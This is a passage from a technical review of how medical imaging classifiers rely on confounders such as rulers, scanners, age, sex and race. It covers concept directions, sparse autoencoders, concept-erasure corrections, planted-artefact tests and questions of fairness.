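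They then replaced the model's final layer with one that receives only the image's score along each concept direction. A user can mark a concept as irrelevant, and further training penalises the model if its output changes with that concept's score. To test this, they built ConfDerm, a set of 3,576 dermoscopic images in five parts. In one part, every benign training image had dark borders and no benign test image did. They report that the method removed confounding behaviour and improved performance.

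This correction depends on each direction representing only the concept it is labeled with. Suppose the directions for "ruler" and for a clinical concept have a cosine similarity of 0.5. An image that lies one unit along the ruler direction then scores 0.5 on the clinical concept. If the user marks "ruler" as irrelevant, the model can still detect rulers through the clinical score.

Nicolson and colleagues used this application to show what such checks might reveal. They could not repeat the original experiment because its dataset was not public, so they trained their own network on ISIC 2019, where it reached an AUC of 0.91. They also computed TCAV scores, which Yan and colleagues had not done. They therefore tested how well concept directions work for such images rather than testing the original model.

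The study used the same 12 clinical concepts and added three possible confounding factors, labelled by hand: dark corners, dark borders and rulers. For each concept, it used 70 example images and fitted 30 directions, each with different random negatives. The probes were much more accurate for the confounding factors than for the clinical concepts.

| Probe set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clinical concept against random images | 50–65% |
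| Clinical concept against images labelled "absent" | 60–75% |
| Possible confounding factor | 80–90% |

If the two groups are equal in size, guessing is right 50% of the time, so some of the clinical directions were close to meaningless. This uneven quality can bias an audit. A direction for rulers is easier to fit well than one for irregular blood vessels, so the difference between their scores partly reflects how well each direction was fitted.

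Using the "absent" images as negatives made the probes more accurate, but directions with opposite meanings were often the most similar to each other. For example, the direction for regular vascular structures had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vascular structures and zero or below with all the others. This pattern disappeared with random negatives. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that it arose because the opposite concepts shared their negative images.

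A small calculation supports this explanation. Suppose visible vessels add **p** to the activations, a regular pattern adds a perpendicular vector **r**, and an irregular pattern subtracts **r**. Compared with images without vessels, regular vessels give the direction **p** + **r** and irregular ones give **p** − **r**. The dot product of these directions is ‖**p**‖² − ‖**r**‖², which is positive whenever the presence of vessels changes the activations more than their regularity does. Both directions then mostly represent the presence of vessels. Comparing regular vessels directly with irregular ones gives 2**r**, which matches the label better.

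Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical concept directions could give meaningful TCAV scores, because one set separated the images poorly and the other did not seem to represent the intended concepts. Yet irregular and atypical structures scored high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect, and the scores for many concepts agreed across layers whichever negative examples the team used. Agreement with medical knowledge and between layers is therefore not enough to validate a direction.

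The directions for the confounding factors were better, but the results were still inconclusive. In the early layers, the spatial norms for "dark borders" were high only at the top of the image, so the team refitted the directions on randomly flipped images. This made the probes more accurate and produced significant scores in more layers, although the norms hardly changed. The model then appeared to be sensitive to dark corners, but the scores varied widely between refits. For rulers, the scores suggested a positive influence on the malignant class in one layer and a negative influence in a later one. The two probes differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the team could not use accuracy to decide which layer to trust.

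### What a "race" or "sex" direction contains

Rulers and dark corners are at least visible, but nobody can check what a "race" direction represents by looking for race in the radiographs.

Gichoya and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for how their networks predicted race from medical images. The networks still predicted race from chest radiographs with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99 among patients with similar body-mass indices. On mammograms, the image-based AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.54 for breast density alone and 0.61 for density combined with age. The measured traits therefore do not account for most of the signal, but many weak traces, rather than a single source, could still add up to a high AUC.

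Some of those traces come from how staff take the image. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that these technical factors affect how networks recognise race, and that reducing their influence also reduces underdiagnosis bias, a tendency to miss disease more often in some groups. A "race" direction may therefore partly reflect technical settings. Suppose portable radiographs are more common among Black patients in one collection. A pneumonia model that responds to portable radiographs would then have a non-zero derivative along the "race" direction, even if it used no other trace of race. Fitting the direction within one disease class would not solve this, because the difference in equipment would remain.

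An investigator needs to know whether the model responds to portable radiographs or to anatomy, because the remedies differ. Standardising the images or balancing the equipment in the training data might help in the first case, but neither would help in the second.

DREAM, a 2025 framework by Gadgil, DeGrave and colleagues, aims to discover how networks predict protected attributes. Networks can predict a patient's sex from dermoscopic images with an AUC of about 0.78 at sites that contributed no training images. Reweighting the test images so that hair is equally common in men and women removes about 37% of the gap between that AUC and 0.5. Balancing hair, age, redness, rulers and three other features together removes about 44% of the gap, leaving more than half of it unexplained. The figure for hair may be too high, because balancing hair also partly balances anything that tends to occur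 with it.

A "sex" direction fitted to such images will probably point partly towards hair. Whether that counts as contamination depends on the research question, because men do tend to have more body hair, which makes hair part of how sex appears in a skin image. Rulers have no such link to sex, so a direction that includes them reflects how particular clinics took their photographs. If an investigator matches men and women on hair, a direction fitted to the matched images measures the remaining differences between them, which may no longer be what the investigator meant by "sex".

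Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, trained an image generator together with a classifier's output, then changed one feature of the generated image at a time. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists examined the features that most affected the classifier's prediction and suggested what each one represented. In chest radiographs, underexposure was associated with a prediction of "abnormal". In photographs of the eye, makeup was associated with a prediction of low haemoglobin, possibly because makeup and anaemia are both more common in women. Lang and colleagues stress that their method generates hypotheses and does not establish causes. The interpretations also depend on the panel, which could overlook a change that none of its members recognises.

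### Matched probe sets

Matching is the most direct remedy for entanglement caused by the choice of images. It uses positive and negative images with the same distribution of disease, age, equipment and anything else that should not enter the direction. Its main drawback is that it discards images. If each site in the two-site example supplied 1,000 images, a matched set could include at most 200 with the disease and 200 without it from each site, discarding 60% of the data.

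The labels used for matching can be too coarse. If patients with the disease are more severely ill at site B, with d = 1.5 instead of 1, the difference of means among these patients is **u** + 0.5**v**, and the model again appears to rely on the site. Using only healthy patients avoids differences in severity, but healthy patients may still differ in age or build between sites.

Images of the same tissue from two scanners avoid most of these problems. Each pair shares the patient and the disease, so the two sets of activations differ only through the effect of the scanner and random variation. *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) used 8,141 such aligned images of prostate tissue from each of two scanning set-ups. Pathology suits this approach because a laboratory can scan a slide again. Radiology departments could rarely justify a second X-ray for this purpose, and the approach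 can't be used for race, which can't be varied between images of the same patient.

Matching removes only the entanglement that the probe images introduce. If the network itself represents site and disease along directions **u** and **v** that are not perpendicular, the derivative along a perfectly fitted **u** is **u** · **v**. This sensitivity is real, since changing the site would change the output by that amount.

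### Comparing directions with each other

Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing the cosine between every pair of concept directions and checking whether the results make sense. In the two-site example with equal numbers of images from each site, the difference of means for disease is 0.6**u** + **v**. Its cosine with the "site" direction is 1.2/1.36, or about 0.88, although **u** and **v** are perpendicular. A value this high would be a sign that at least one label is incomplete.

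The cosine does not show where the overlap comes from, but refitting both directions on matched images can help identify the source. In the example, the cosine drops to 0 after refitting, so the probe images caused the overlap. If it had stayed high after careful matching, the network would have been the more likely cause. A table of cosines also covers only the attributes for which someone has fitted a direction, so it would miss that a "race" direction includes exposure settings if nobody had fitted a direction for exposure.

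### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without a probe set. It is a small network that rewrites each activation vector **z** as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Witte and colleagues used a common version:

**h** = ReLU(W_e(**z** − **b**_d) + **b**_e) and **ẑ** = W_d**h** + **b**_d.

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The numbers in **h** are called features, the columns of W_d are the dictionary, and **ẑ** is the reconstruction of **z**. Training minimises

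‖**ẑ** − **z**‖² + λ‖**h**‖₁,

where ‖**h**‖₁ is the sum of the features' absolute values. This penalty pushes most features to zero for any one image. The hope is that each remaining feature represents one recognisable thing, such as a scanner's colour cast or a type of gland.

This can fail when attributes are correlated. In the two-site example, a dictionary that contains only **u** and **v** reconstructs every image perfectly, but it uses two features for patients with the disease at site B, giving each a penalty of 2. A third entry, (**u** + **v**)/√2, can represent these patients with one feature and a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. They make up 40% of all images, so the average penalty falls from 1.0 to about 0.77. If all dictionary entries have length one, training will therefore favour a feature that means "site B and disease", the mixture that the investigator wanted to avoid.

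Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained sparse autoencoders on activations from two foundation models, the biomedical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3, using 909,873 CT and MRI slices. A vision-language model wrote descriptions of 100 features per model, and a separate run tried to pick the right description for each feature from five candidates. It succeeded for 83 of the DINOv3 features and 70 of the BiomedParse features, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The descriptions covered imaging method, viewing plane, anatomy and demographics.

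With only ten features, BiomedParse kept 87.8% of its original AUC of 0.907 for recognising anatomy. If this is a simple ratio, the AUC fell to about 0.80, losing about a quarter of its advantage over chance. Wesp and colleagues also tested a network with random weights. In some settings, sparse autoencoders explained up to 91.5% of the variation in its activations, but their features reached an AUC of at most 0.65, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the features are meaningful. The dataset excluded pathological cases, so the experiment could not test whether features for disease are separate from features for confounding factors.

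Features also need names, and naming them from patient records can bring the confounding back. Nerrise, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *GeoSAE*, addressed this for Alzheimer's disease, where age is associated with almost everything. They trained sparse autoencoders on a brain MRI foundation model and named each feature after the clinical variable with which it correlated most strongly once they had adjusted for age. If r_fc is the correlation between feature and variable, and r_fa and r_ca are their correlations with age, the adjusted correlation is

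(r_fc − r_fa r_ca) / √((1 − r_fa²)(1 − r_ca²)).

Suppose a feature correlates at 0.3 with diagnosis and 0.6 with age, and diagnosis correlates at 0.5 with age. The numerator is 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0, so age explains the whole association. Without this adjustment, the team could not have named any feature after Alzheimer's disease, because every feature correlated more strongly with age than with diagnosis.

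The team used the 16 most frequently active features to predict which of 926 people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease, with an AUC of 0.746. The paper reports an AUC of 0.732 for the original 768 activations in one place and 0.687 in another, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Sixteen principal components, a much simpler summary, reached 0.734. The features behaved similarly in an Australian cohort without retraining, and their age-adjusted correlations with diagnosis there correlated at 0.89 with those in the first cohort.

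Naming each feature after its strongest correlate can also hide entanglement, because a feature may correlate with several variables. The possible names included diagnosis, sex, a risk gene and other illnesses, but not the scanner. A separate test found that the scanner's manufacturer was associated with 11 to 29 features per layer, especially in the last three layers. Another 26 of the 161 active features in the main layer were associated with memantine, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. A feature that seems to represent the disease might therefore partly represent the scanner or the treatment, as can happen with chest drains.

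Witte and colleagues tested what happens when a model loses the features that identify the scanning set-up. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish their paired prostate images and ranked the 3,840 features by its weights. They then set the highest-ranked features to zero and trained another classifier to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. The table gives the AUC for the two set-ups in the pairs and for four new ones.

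| Test images | Original activations | All features | 256 features removed | 3,500 features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two paired set-ups | 0.684 | 0.693 | 0.696 | 0.692 |
| Four new set-ups | 0.614 | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.622 |
| "ScanA.thin", one of the four | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.586 |

On the paired set-ups, most of the improvement came from the sparse autoencoder itself, and removing features added only about 0.003. On the new set-ups, the AUC exceeded that of the original activations only after the team removed more than 90% of the features. A hospital without images from the new set-up could not have known to remove so many. For ScanA.thin, the original activations remained the best choice.

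The removed features also encoded more than the scanner. Witte and colleagues examined the images that activated the most scanner-specific features and found that some features responded to empty background, but many responded to similar tissue structures in both set-ups. Removing such a feature could therefore discard information about the tissue as well as the scanner.

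## Testing reliance by changing the representation or the image

A derivative measures how the output responds to a tiny change. Intervening means adding or removing the whole trace of an attribute and recording the new output, which is closer to what reliance means. In the earlier chest-drain example, the derivative was zero for images with a drain, but setting the activation to its value without a drain lowers the output, which shows that the model relies on the drain.

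An investigator can test reliance on an attribute by changing either the activations or the image. Changing the activations requires no image editing, but it assumes that the result resembles what the network would compute for a real image without the attribute. If the investigator edits the image instead, the network computes the activations itself, but the test assumes that the edit alters only the signs of the attribute and not the evidence of disease.

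The assumption about activations can fail in two ways. For example, an attribute might raise two activations, a₁ and a₂, together from 0 to 1, while the fitted direction includes only a₁. If the output is |a₁ − a₂|, it is 0 for every real image, but setting a₁ back to 0 raises it to 1, an effect the attribute never has. If the output is the larger of the two activations, it depends on the attribute, but resetting a₁ changes nothing because a₂ is still 1.

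### Removing a direction from the activations

Projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC) moves every image to the same position along the concept direction **v**. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give a formula equivalent to

**a**′ = **a** − (**v** · **a**)**v** + (**v** · **z**)**v**,

where **v** has length one and **z** is the average activation vector of images without the attribute. The second term removes the image's own position along **v**, and the third replaces it with the average position of the clean images. The rest of the network then computes the score from **a**′. If the score changes, the later layers were using something along **v**. Some users also fine-tune the later layers after the projection, but the result then describes a new model and not the one under investigation.

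Right-reason class artifact compensation (RR-ClArC) changes the network's weights instead. It fine-tunes the network with the loss

L = L_class + λ(∇[**m** · **h**(**a**)] · **v**)².

L_class is the ordinary classification loss, **h**(**a**) is the list of class scores, and **m** gives each class a weight. The term in brackets is the directional derivative from earlier, so the penalty grows with the square of the model's sensitivity to the direction. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty relative to the classification loss. Setting a class's weight in **m** to zero exempts that class from the penalty, which is useful if an attribute is a shortcut for one diagnosis and valid evidence for another.

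Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) aims to make an attribute unreadable to any linear probe while changing the activations as little as possible. For a yes-or-no attribute, let **d** be the difference between the average activations of the images with and without it, **μ** the average over all images, and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. The edit is then

**a**′ = **a** − **d** [**d**ᵀΣ⁻¹(**a** − **μ**)] / (**d**ᵀΣ⁻¹**d**).

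This formula uses both kinds of direction described in the section on computing directions. The weights Σ⁻¹**d** act like a classifier's weights and estimate how much of the attribute an image contains. The edit then subtracts that amount along the difference of means. Afterwards, the two groups have the same average activations, so a logistic regression can do no better than predict the attribute's overall frequency for every image.

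### What removal leaves behind and what it destroys

The earlier example with two activations, a₁ = t + n and a₂ = n, shows how much the choice of edit matters. The model's output is a₁ + a₂, half of all images have the attribute, and n averages zero. The table shows one image with n = 2, both with the attribute (t = 1) and without it (t = 0).

| Edit | Activations with the attribute | Activations without it | Outputs |
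|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2) | (2, 2) | 5 and 4 |
| Project out the classifier's direction, (1, −1)/√2 | (2.5, 2.5) | (2, 2) | 5 and 4 |
| Project out the difference of means, (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 2 and 2 |
| LEACE | (2.5, 2) | (2.5, 2) | 4.5 and 4.5 |

The classifier's direction separates the two groups perfectly, but projecting it out leaves the attribute readable and its effect on the output unchanged. An investigator who saw no change in the output would wrongly conclude that the model does not rely on the attribute. Projecting out the difference of means removes the attribute but also removes the copy of n in a₁. If n is evidence of disease, it now contributes to the output once instead of twice. LEACE removes the attribute and keeps both copies of n.

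LEACE is also limited because its guarantee covers only linear probes, and the later layers of a network are usually non-linear. In the earlier example of portable and fixed scanners, the scanner could be identified only by whether two signs agreed, so the two groups can have the same average representation. LEACE would then change nothing, although a later layer could still identify the scanner.

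LEACE can also remove valid information when the attribute and the disease are correlated. In the example of two sites with disease rates of 20% at site A and 80% at site B, applying LEACE to all patients lowers the score of an ill patient at site B from 1 to 0.7 and raises that of an ill patient at site A from 1 to 1.3, even if the model uses no information about the site. For the same reason, Delzer and Bender advise fitting the direction within one class for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC.

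Zaigrajew and colleagues measured both kinds of failure in large vision networks. They measured side effects by projecting out a concept's direction and recording how much accuracy fell on images without that concept. For four kinds of artefact in skin-lesion images, one network lost an average of 1.6 percentage points when the direction came from a support vector machine and 9.0 points when it was the difference of means. The margins are wide (±2.3 and ±6.7) because there were only four artefacts. The difference was much clearer for 39 concepts in celebrity face photographs (0.02 against 15.3 points).

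An edit that removes little of a concept also does little damage, so the support vector machine's small loss does not show that it removed the concept cleanly. The team therefore used photographs with an added watermark to measure how much of the accuracy loss caused by the watermark remained after the projection. In one pairing of watermark and class, 39% of the loss remained with the support vector machine's direction and 11% with the difference of means. In another, the figures were 69% and 19%. The difference of means removed more of the watermark's effect, but on the skin and face images it also removed more information unrelated to the concept, much as in the two-activation example.

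Noise and blur were harder to remove. Directions from both methods identified the noisy images perfectly, but projecting out the difference of means recovered only about 4% of the lost accuracy, and projecting out the support vector machine's direction recovered none. For blur, the difference of means recovered about 9%. Scanners also differ in noise and sharpness, so if removing one "scanner" direction didn't change a medical model's output, that would be weak evidence that the model ignores the scanner.

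### Planted artefacts in four medical datasets

An artefact that the investigator adds to an image avoids most of these problems, because the patient and the disease stay the same. Pahde and colleagues used this approach to test Reveal2Revise, a procedure that finds a suspected shortcut, fits a direction to it, corrects the model and then measures its reliance again. They planted one artefact in a single class of each of four datasets:

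| Dataset | Task | Planted artefact | Share of the class with the artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019, 25,331 skin images | Eight types of lesion | Black ring, as if seen through a microscope | 20% of melanomas |
| HyperKvasir, 10,662 endoscopy images | Disease or no disease | Timestamp | 10% of images with disease |
| CheXpert, 28,878 chest radiographs | Enlarged heart or not | Increased brightness | 10% of enlarged hearts |
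| PTB-XL, 21,837 heart-rhythm recordings | 23 heart conditions | Constant signal in the first second of one lead | 50% of recordings with a thickened left ventricle |

After training, they tested each network on ordinary images and on a "biased" test set, in which they had added the artefact to images of every class. A network that ignored the artefact would perform equally well on both. The accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, fell from 0.87 to 0.28 when the ring was added, and the share of non-melanoma lesions that it classified as melanoma rose from 2% to 85%. Four-fifths of the melanomas in training had no ring, so a network can learn a shortcut even when most images of a class lack it.

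The ring also covers part of the image, which could reduce accuracy even in a network that had never learned the shortcut. Pahde and colleagues could have measured this effect by running the same test on networks trained without the artefacts, but they did not report doing so. Still, covering part of the image would not by itself push nearly all the errors towards melanoma, so the shortcut is by far the more likely explanation.

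The team then corrected the networks, and the table gives the results for ResNet50. The TCAV deviation is |TCAV − 0.5|, where zero should mean no sensitivity. "Reactive" P-ClArC applies the projection only to images that meet a condition, such as appearing to contain the artefact.

| Artefact | Correction | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, biased images | TCAV deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | None | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
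| Ring | RR-ClArC | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Ring | P-ClArC | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Ring | Reactive P-ClArC | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Timestamp | None | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Timestamp | RR-ClArC | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Timestamp | P-ClArC | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Timestamp | Reactive P-ClArC | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Brightness | None | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Brightness | RR-ClArC | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
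| Brightness | P-ClArC | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Brightness | Reactive P-ClArC | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.30 |

RR-ClArC nearly closed the gap between clean and biased images for the timestamp and the brightness shift, and closed most of it for the ring. P-ClArC also helped on the biased images but reduced accuracy on the clean ones. The drop was largest in VGG16, an older network, where using P-ClArC to correct for the ring cut accuracy on clean images from 0.85 to 0.42. The reactive version of P-ClArC kept it at 0.84, which suggests the projection was removing useful information from images without a ring.

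For localised artefacts, the team also tried a pixel-level correction called "right for the right reasons" (RRR). It penalises the output's gradient with respect to the pixels inside a mask that marks the artefact. In VGG16 it raised accuracy on images with the ring from 0.25 to 0.73, compared with 0.64 for RR-ClArC, but in ResNet50 it reached only 0.51. It cannot correct the brightness shift, because the mask would have to cover the whole image.

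Pahde and colleagues produced some of the masks for RRR automatically, instead of relying on human annotators, by tracing an image's position along the concept direction back to its pixels. These masks overlapped poorly with the true ring because the networks responded only to its inner border. In VGG16, they still worked about as well as the exact masks (0.70 to 0.73 on biased images).

For artefacts that were already in the data, the study instead measured how well a fitted direction ranked new images with the artefact above those without it. The ranking was almost perfect for rulers in skin images, with an AUC of at least 0.99 in every layer the team tested in VGG16 and ResNet50. For pacemakers in chest radiographs, the AUC in VGG16 was 0.70 in an early layer and 0.98 in a later one. The rankings also revealed rulers and pacemakers that the annotators had missed.

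Clusters of heatmaps suggested that the networks used rulers to identify melanoma and pacemakers to identify an enlarged heart. However, the team reported accuracy before and after correction only for the planted artefacts. They did not test how much the networks relied on real rulers and pacemakers, or whether the corrections would have reduced that reliance.

### Low sensitivity is not proof of correction

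RR-ClArC trains a model to have a small derivative along one direction, so a small derivative afterwards shows only that the training met its objective. The results for a third kind of network, a vision transformer, show how misleading a small derivative can be. For this network, the team reported the sensitivity itself instead of the TCAV deviation.

| Artefact | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after RR-ClArC | Accuracy on biased images before | Accuracy after RR-ClArC |
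|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1.47 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Timestamp | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Brightness | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

The biased images show that the transformer still relied on the artefacts almost as much as before, although the sensitivity measure indicated a complete correction in all three cases. RRR left some sensitivity to the ring (0.24) but raised accuracy on the biased images to 0.59.

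One possible reason is that the fitted direction covered only part of the artefact's effect on the activations. Suppose the artefact shifts them by 2**v** + **u**, where **u** is perpendicular to **v**, and the output rises by 1 for each unit along either direction. The artefact then raises the output by 3. The penalty can reduce the derivative along **v** to zero, but the artefact still raises the output by 1 through **u**, and fine-tuning could even increase that amount. Another possibility is that the output levels off around the training images, as in the drain example, so the derivative there is zero even though the whole artefact still changes the output.

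The TCAV deviation can also overstate a model's reliance on a confounder. P-ClArC raised ResNet50's accuracy on brightened radiographs from 0.44 to 0.76, but the deviation hardly changed (0.33 to 0.30). In the heart recordings, P-ClArC cut the false-positive rate for the affected diagnosis from 43% to 2% on the biased test set, while the deviation rose from 0.06 to 0.10. P-ClArC's projection removes differences between images along the concept direction, but it can do this without retraining the later layers, so those layers may remain sensitive to that direction.

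A corrected model needs a test that was not used in the correction. For a planted artefact, the obvious test is accuracy on biased images. For other attributes, an investigator could fit a new direction to fresh probe images after the correction. A new direction is also necessary because fine-tuning can rearrange the activations, so the old one may no longer point towards the attribute.

### Counterfactual images

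For attributes such as sex or hospital, the closest substitute for a planted artefact is a counterfactual image, which is a real image altered by a generative model. If the generator changes only the signs of the patient's sex, the change in the diagnostic model's disease score measures how much that model relies on those signs.

It is difficult to change only the sex or site in an image, because a generator learns from images in which these may be correlated with disease. If pneumonia is more common at site B, a generator that makes a radiograph look as if it came from site B may also add a faint infiltrate. The disease score would then rise even in a model that responds only to infiltrates. A doctor who does not know which images were edited could check whether the signs of disease have changed. The investigator should also have the generator reproduce the image without changing the site,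 because regenerating it may itself affect the score.

Some generators search for a small change to the image that reverses the model's decision, rather than changing a named attribute. A person then inspects what changed. Delzer and Bender give an example from face photographs in which a bold watermark usually accompanied the label "smiling". To turn "not smiling" into "smiling", the generator made the watermark bolder and did not change the mouth. The changes must be realistic, because a nearly invisible pattern of noise can also reverse a network's decision without revealing anything about the features it normally uses.

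Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses such images to correct the model. A teacher, ideally a human expert, judges whether the true class has changed in each altered image. If it has not, the model reversed its decision because of something irrelevant. CFKD then adds the image to the training data with its original label, which gives the model an example in which the shortcut leads to the wrong answer. Nobody has to label the confounding factor in advance, but the method needs a generator that works well on the images in question and a teacher who can recognise the disease in them.

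Physical pairs don't require a generator. For example, Witte and colleagues used prostate slides scanned on two set-ups. An investigator could compare a model's scores for the same tissue across the two set-ups and attribute any consistent difference to the scanning.

### Test sets that break the correlation

An investigator can also break or reverse the link between attribute and disease without altering any image, by selecting existing images for the test set so that the attribute no longer predicts the diagnosis or predicts the opposite one. Juodelyte and colleagues' test with artificial tags reversed the link.

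Delzer and Bender applied the idea to Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue with and without breast cancer. They used images from two hospitals whose slides differ in colour. In the training data, 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. The network classified 99% of the validation images correctly, but these had the same skew. On a test set with equal numbers from every combination of hospital and diagnosis, it classified only 55% correctly overall and 9% in the worst of the four groups.

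Such a drop is strong evidence that the network relied on something associated with the hospital, but it does not show what that was. In one hospital's images, for example, a few slides had a black bar across them. Every other difference between the hospitals, including their patients and disease severity, also varies with the selection. A planted artefact or a paired scan can separate these explanations, but a selected test set has the advantage of using only real images.

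### When few images contradict the shortcut

Delzer and Bender mainly wanted to compare five correction methods when data are scarce and the shortcut is very strong, as is common in medicine. They tested P-ClArC, RR-ClArC, CFKD and two methods that do not use concept directions. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of images from each combination of diagnosis and attribute. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) gives more weight during training to whichever combination the model performs worst on.

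Most of the study's datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images. A combination that contradicted the shortcut, such as cancerous tissue from the "healthy" hospital, had only eight training and two validation images. The study used synthetic squares, celebrity faces and two medical collections. The second medical collection, Follicles, contains 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, which the network had to classify as resting or growing. The correct criterion is the number of cell layers, but growing follicles are usually larger, so size is a natural shortcut.

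The table gives accuracy averaged over the four combinations in the medical tests, when the methods that needed attribute labels received correct ones.

| Method | Camelyon17, both classes skewed | Camelyon17, only cancer skewed | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55.3% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| DFR | 63.2% | 81.8% | 82.7% |
| Group DRO | 72.6% | 81.0% | 79.2% |
| P-ClArC | 72.1% | 81.5% | 76.6% |
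| RR-ClArC | 81.3% | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| CFKD | 78.7% | 75.4% | 83.9% |

CFKD did best in six of the study's nine tests and second best in two more. In the medical tests, however, it came first only on Follicles, where it beat DFR by about one point, and it gave no improvement when only the cancer images were skewed. P-ClArC was the only explanation-based method that improved results on every dataset.

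The comparison was somewhat uneven. CFKD's teacher was a network trained on balanced data instead of a human expert, so CFKD drew on information the other methods did not have. The other methods, however, received correct attribute labels, which CFKD does not need. DFR normally uses data the network has not seen, but here it had to reuse training images, most of which the network already classified perfectly. CFKD also comes from a 2023 paper whose lead author appears to be the same Bender. CFKD's lead needs confirmation from another group, with human teachers, though these limitations do not invalidate the results.

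Correct attribute labels are often unavailable, so Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels from spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups images with similar heatmaps so that a person can identify the groups. SpRAy worked well for the synthetic squares but poorly for most other data. On Camelyon17 with both classes skewed, it grouped healthy images by the black bar instead of by hospital, and the team could not obtain usable labels. On Follicles, only 63% of the images that SpRAy placed among the small growing follicles had the correct size label. With these labels, RR-ClArC's accuracy on Follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, lower than with no correction.

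Choosing between versions of a corrected model was also difficult, even with perfect labels. Each method has settings, such as the layer for the direction or the strength of the penalty, and the team chose the settings with the best average accuracy over the four combinations in the validation data. When a combination has only two images, classifying one of them differently changes that average by 12.5 percentage points, so a poor model can score well by luck. If a poor model has a 30% chance of classifying each of the two images correctly, it gets both right 9% of the time, and a search through 100 independent settings would produce about nine poor models that look perfect on that combination.

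The settings chosen on the validation data were sometimes not the best ones for the test data. In a task with blond and non-blond celebrities, P-ClArC worked best in the first layer on the validation data but in the sixth layer on the test data. On Follicles, where even the smallest combination had more than two validation images, the selected version of P-ClArC used a support vector machine's direction and reached 76.6%. The same settings with the difference of means would have reached 81.1%, but finding this out required the test labels. RR-ClArC was especially sensitive to its settings, and good settings for one dataset often failed on another, even when only the degree of skew differed.

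A hospital with only a handful of images that contradict the shortcut may therefore gain more by collecting additional ones than by trying another correction method. Some of the new images should go into the validation data to help select a good correction, and others into a separate test set to check whether it worked.

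## When reliance on a protected attribute is a fault

Showing that a model relies on a patient's age, sex or race does not show that this reliance is wrong or harms anyone. A model may use age as a good doctor would. It may use race without any medical reason, but so slightly that no diagnosis changes. A model may also perform worse for one group than another without using group membership, for example because it was trained on too few images from that group.

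### Age, breast tissue and race

Suppose a sign on a scan is four times as common in people with a disease as in people without it, and that 10% of younger patients and 30% of older patients have the disease. The sign then raises the probability of disease to 31% in a younger patient and 63% in an older one. A model that ignored age would give both patients the same score, which would be too high for one or too low for the other. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument about Alzheimer's disease, for which age is an established risk factor. The paper recommends that developers encourage a model to use age-related features of a brain scan, and says they may even need to supply the patient's age separately if the model cannot estimate it accurately from the scan.

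A model can still give age too much weight. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* warns that a model may rely on a protected attribute and neglect more direct evidence of disease, which amounts to stereotyping. Such shortcuts are likely to cause more errors in unusual patients, such as men with breast cancer.

Breast tissue can obscure part of a chest radiograph and make disease harder to detect. In *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) argue that a model should be less confident when this happens, even if the disease is the same. A model that responds to breast tissue may therefore be working correctly. But the same shadow becomes a shortcut if the women in the training data are sicker than the men, as in the radiographs Achara and colleagues selected. The derivative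 along a "sex" direction could be the same in both cases.

Race is a social category, and many of its links to disease depend on circumstances such as income or access to care. Jones and colleagues give the example of a dermatology clinic that some racial groups find harder to reach. Suppose skin cancer is equally common in two groups, but most members of one group get an appointment only if they have cancer. Cancer will then be more common in that group's images, so a model may learn to raise its score for the group. The model would be accurate in that clinic but would overdiagnose the group in a screening programme open to everyone. A "race" direction may also include differences in equipment, which are not facts about the patient.

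### Which differences a model should learn

Jones and colleagues sort differences between groups by whether they arise in how common the disease is, how it looks, or how people label it. For each kind, they give an example of a difference that a model should learn and one that it should not.

| Difference between groups | Example a model should learn | Example a model should not learn |
|---|---|---|
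| How common the disease is | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to a clinic changes how common skin cancer is in the data |
| How the disease looks | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because of breast density | Local referral rules mean that patients in one area have their scans at a later stage of disease |
| How people label it | Doctors consider age when they distinguish osteoporosis from similar conditions | Software labels radiology reports less accurately in one language than in another |

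In all six examples, the dataset is biased in a technical sense. Let Y be the label, X_Z the features of the image that the disease causes, and X_A the features that reveal the patient's group. Leaving aside how patients entered the dataset, Jones and colleagues call it unbiased if

P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z),

which means that the group adds nothing once the signs of disease are known. The invented example above violates this condition, because age changes the probability from 31% to 63% for the same sign. "Bias" in this sense covers justified and unjustified differences alike.

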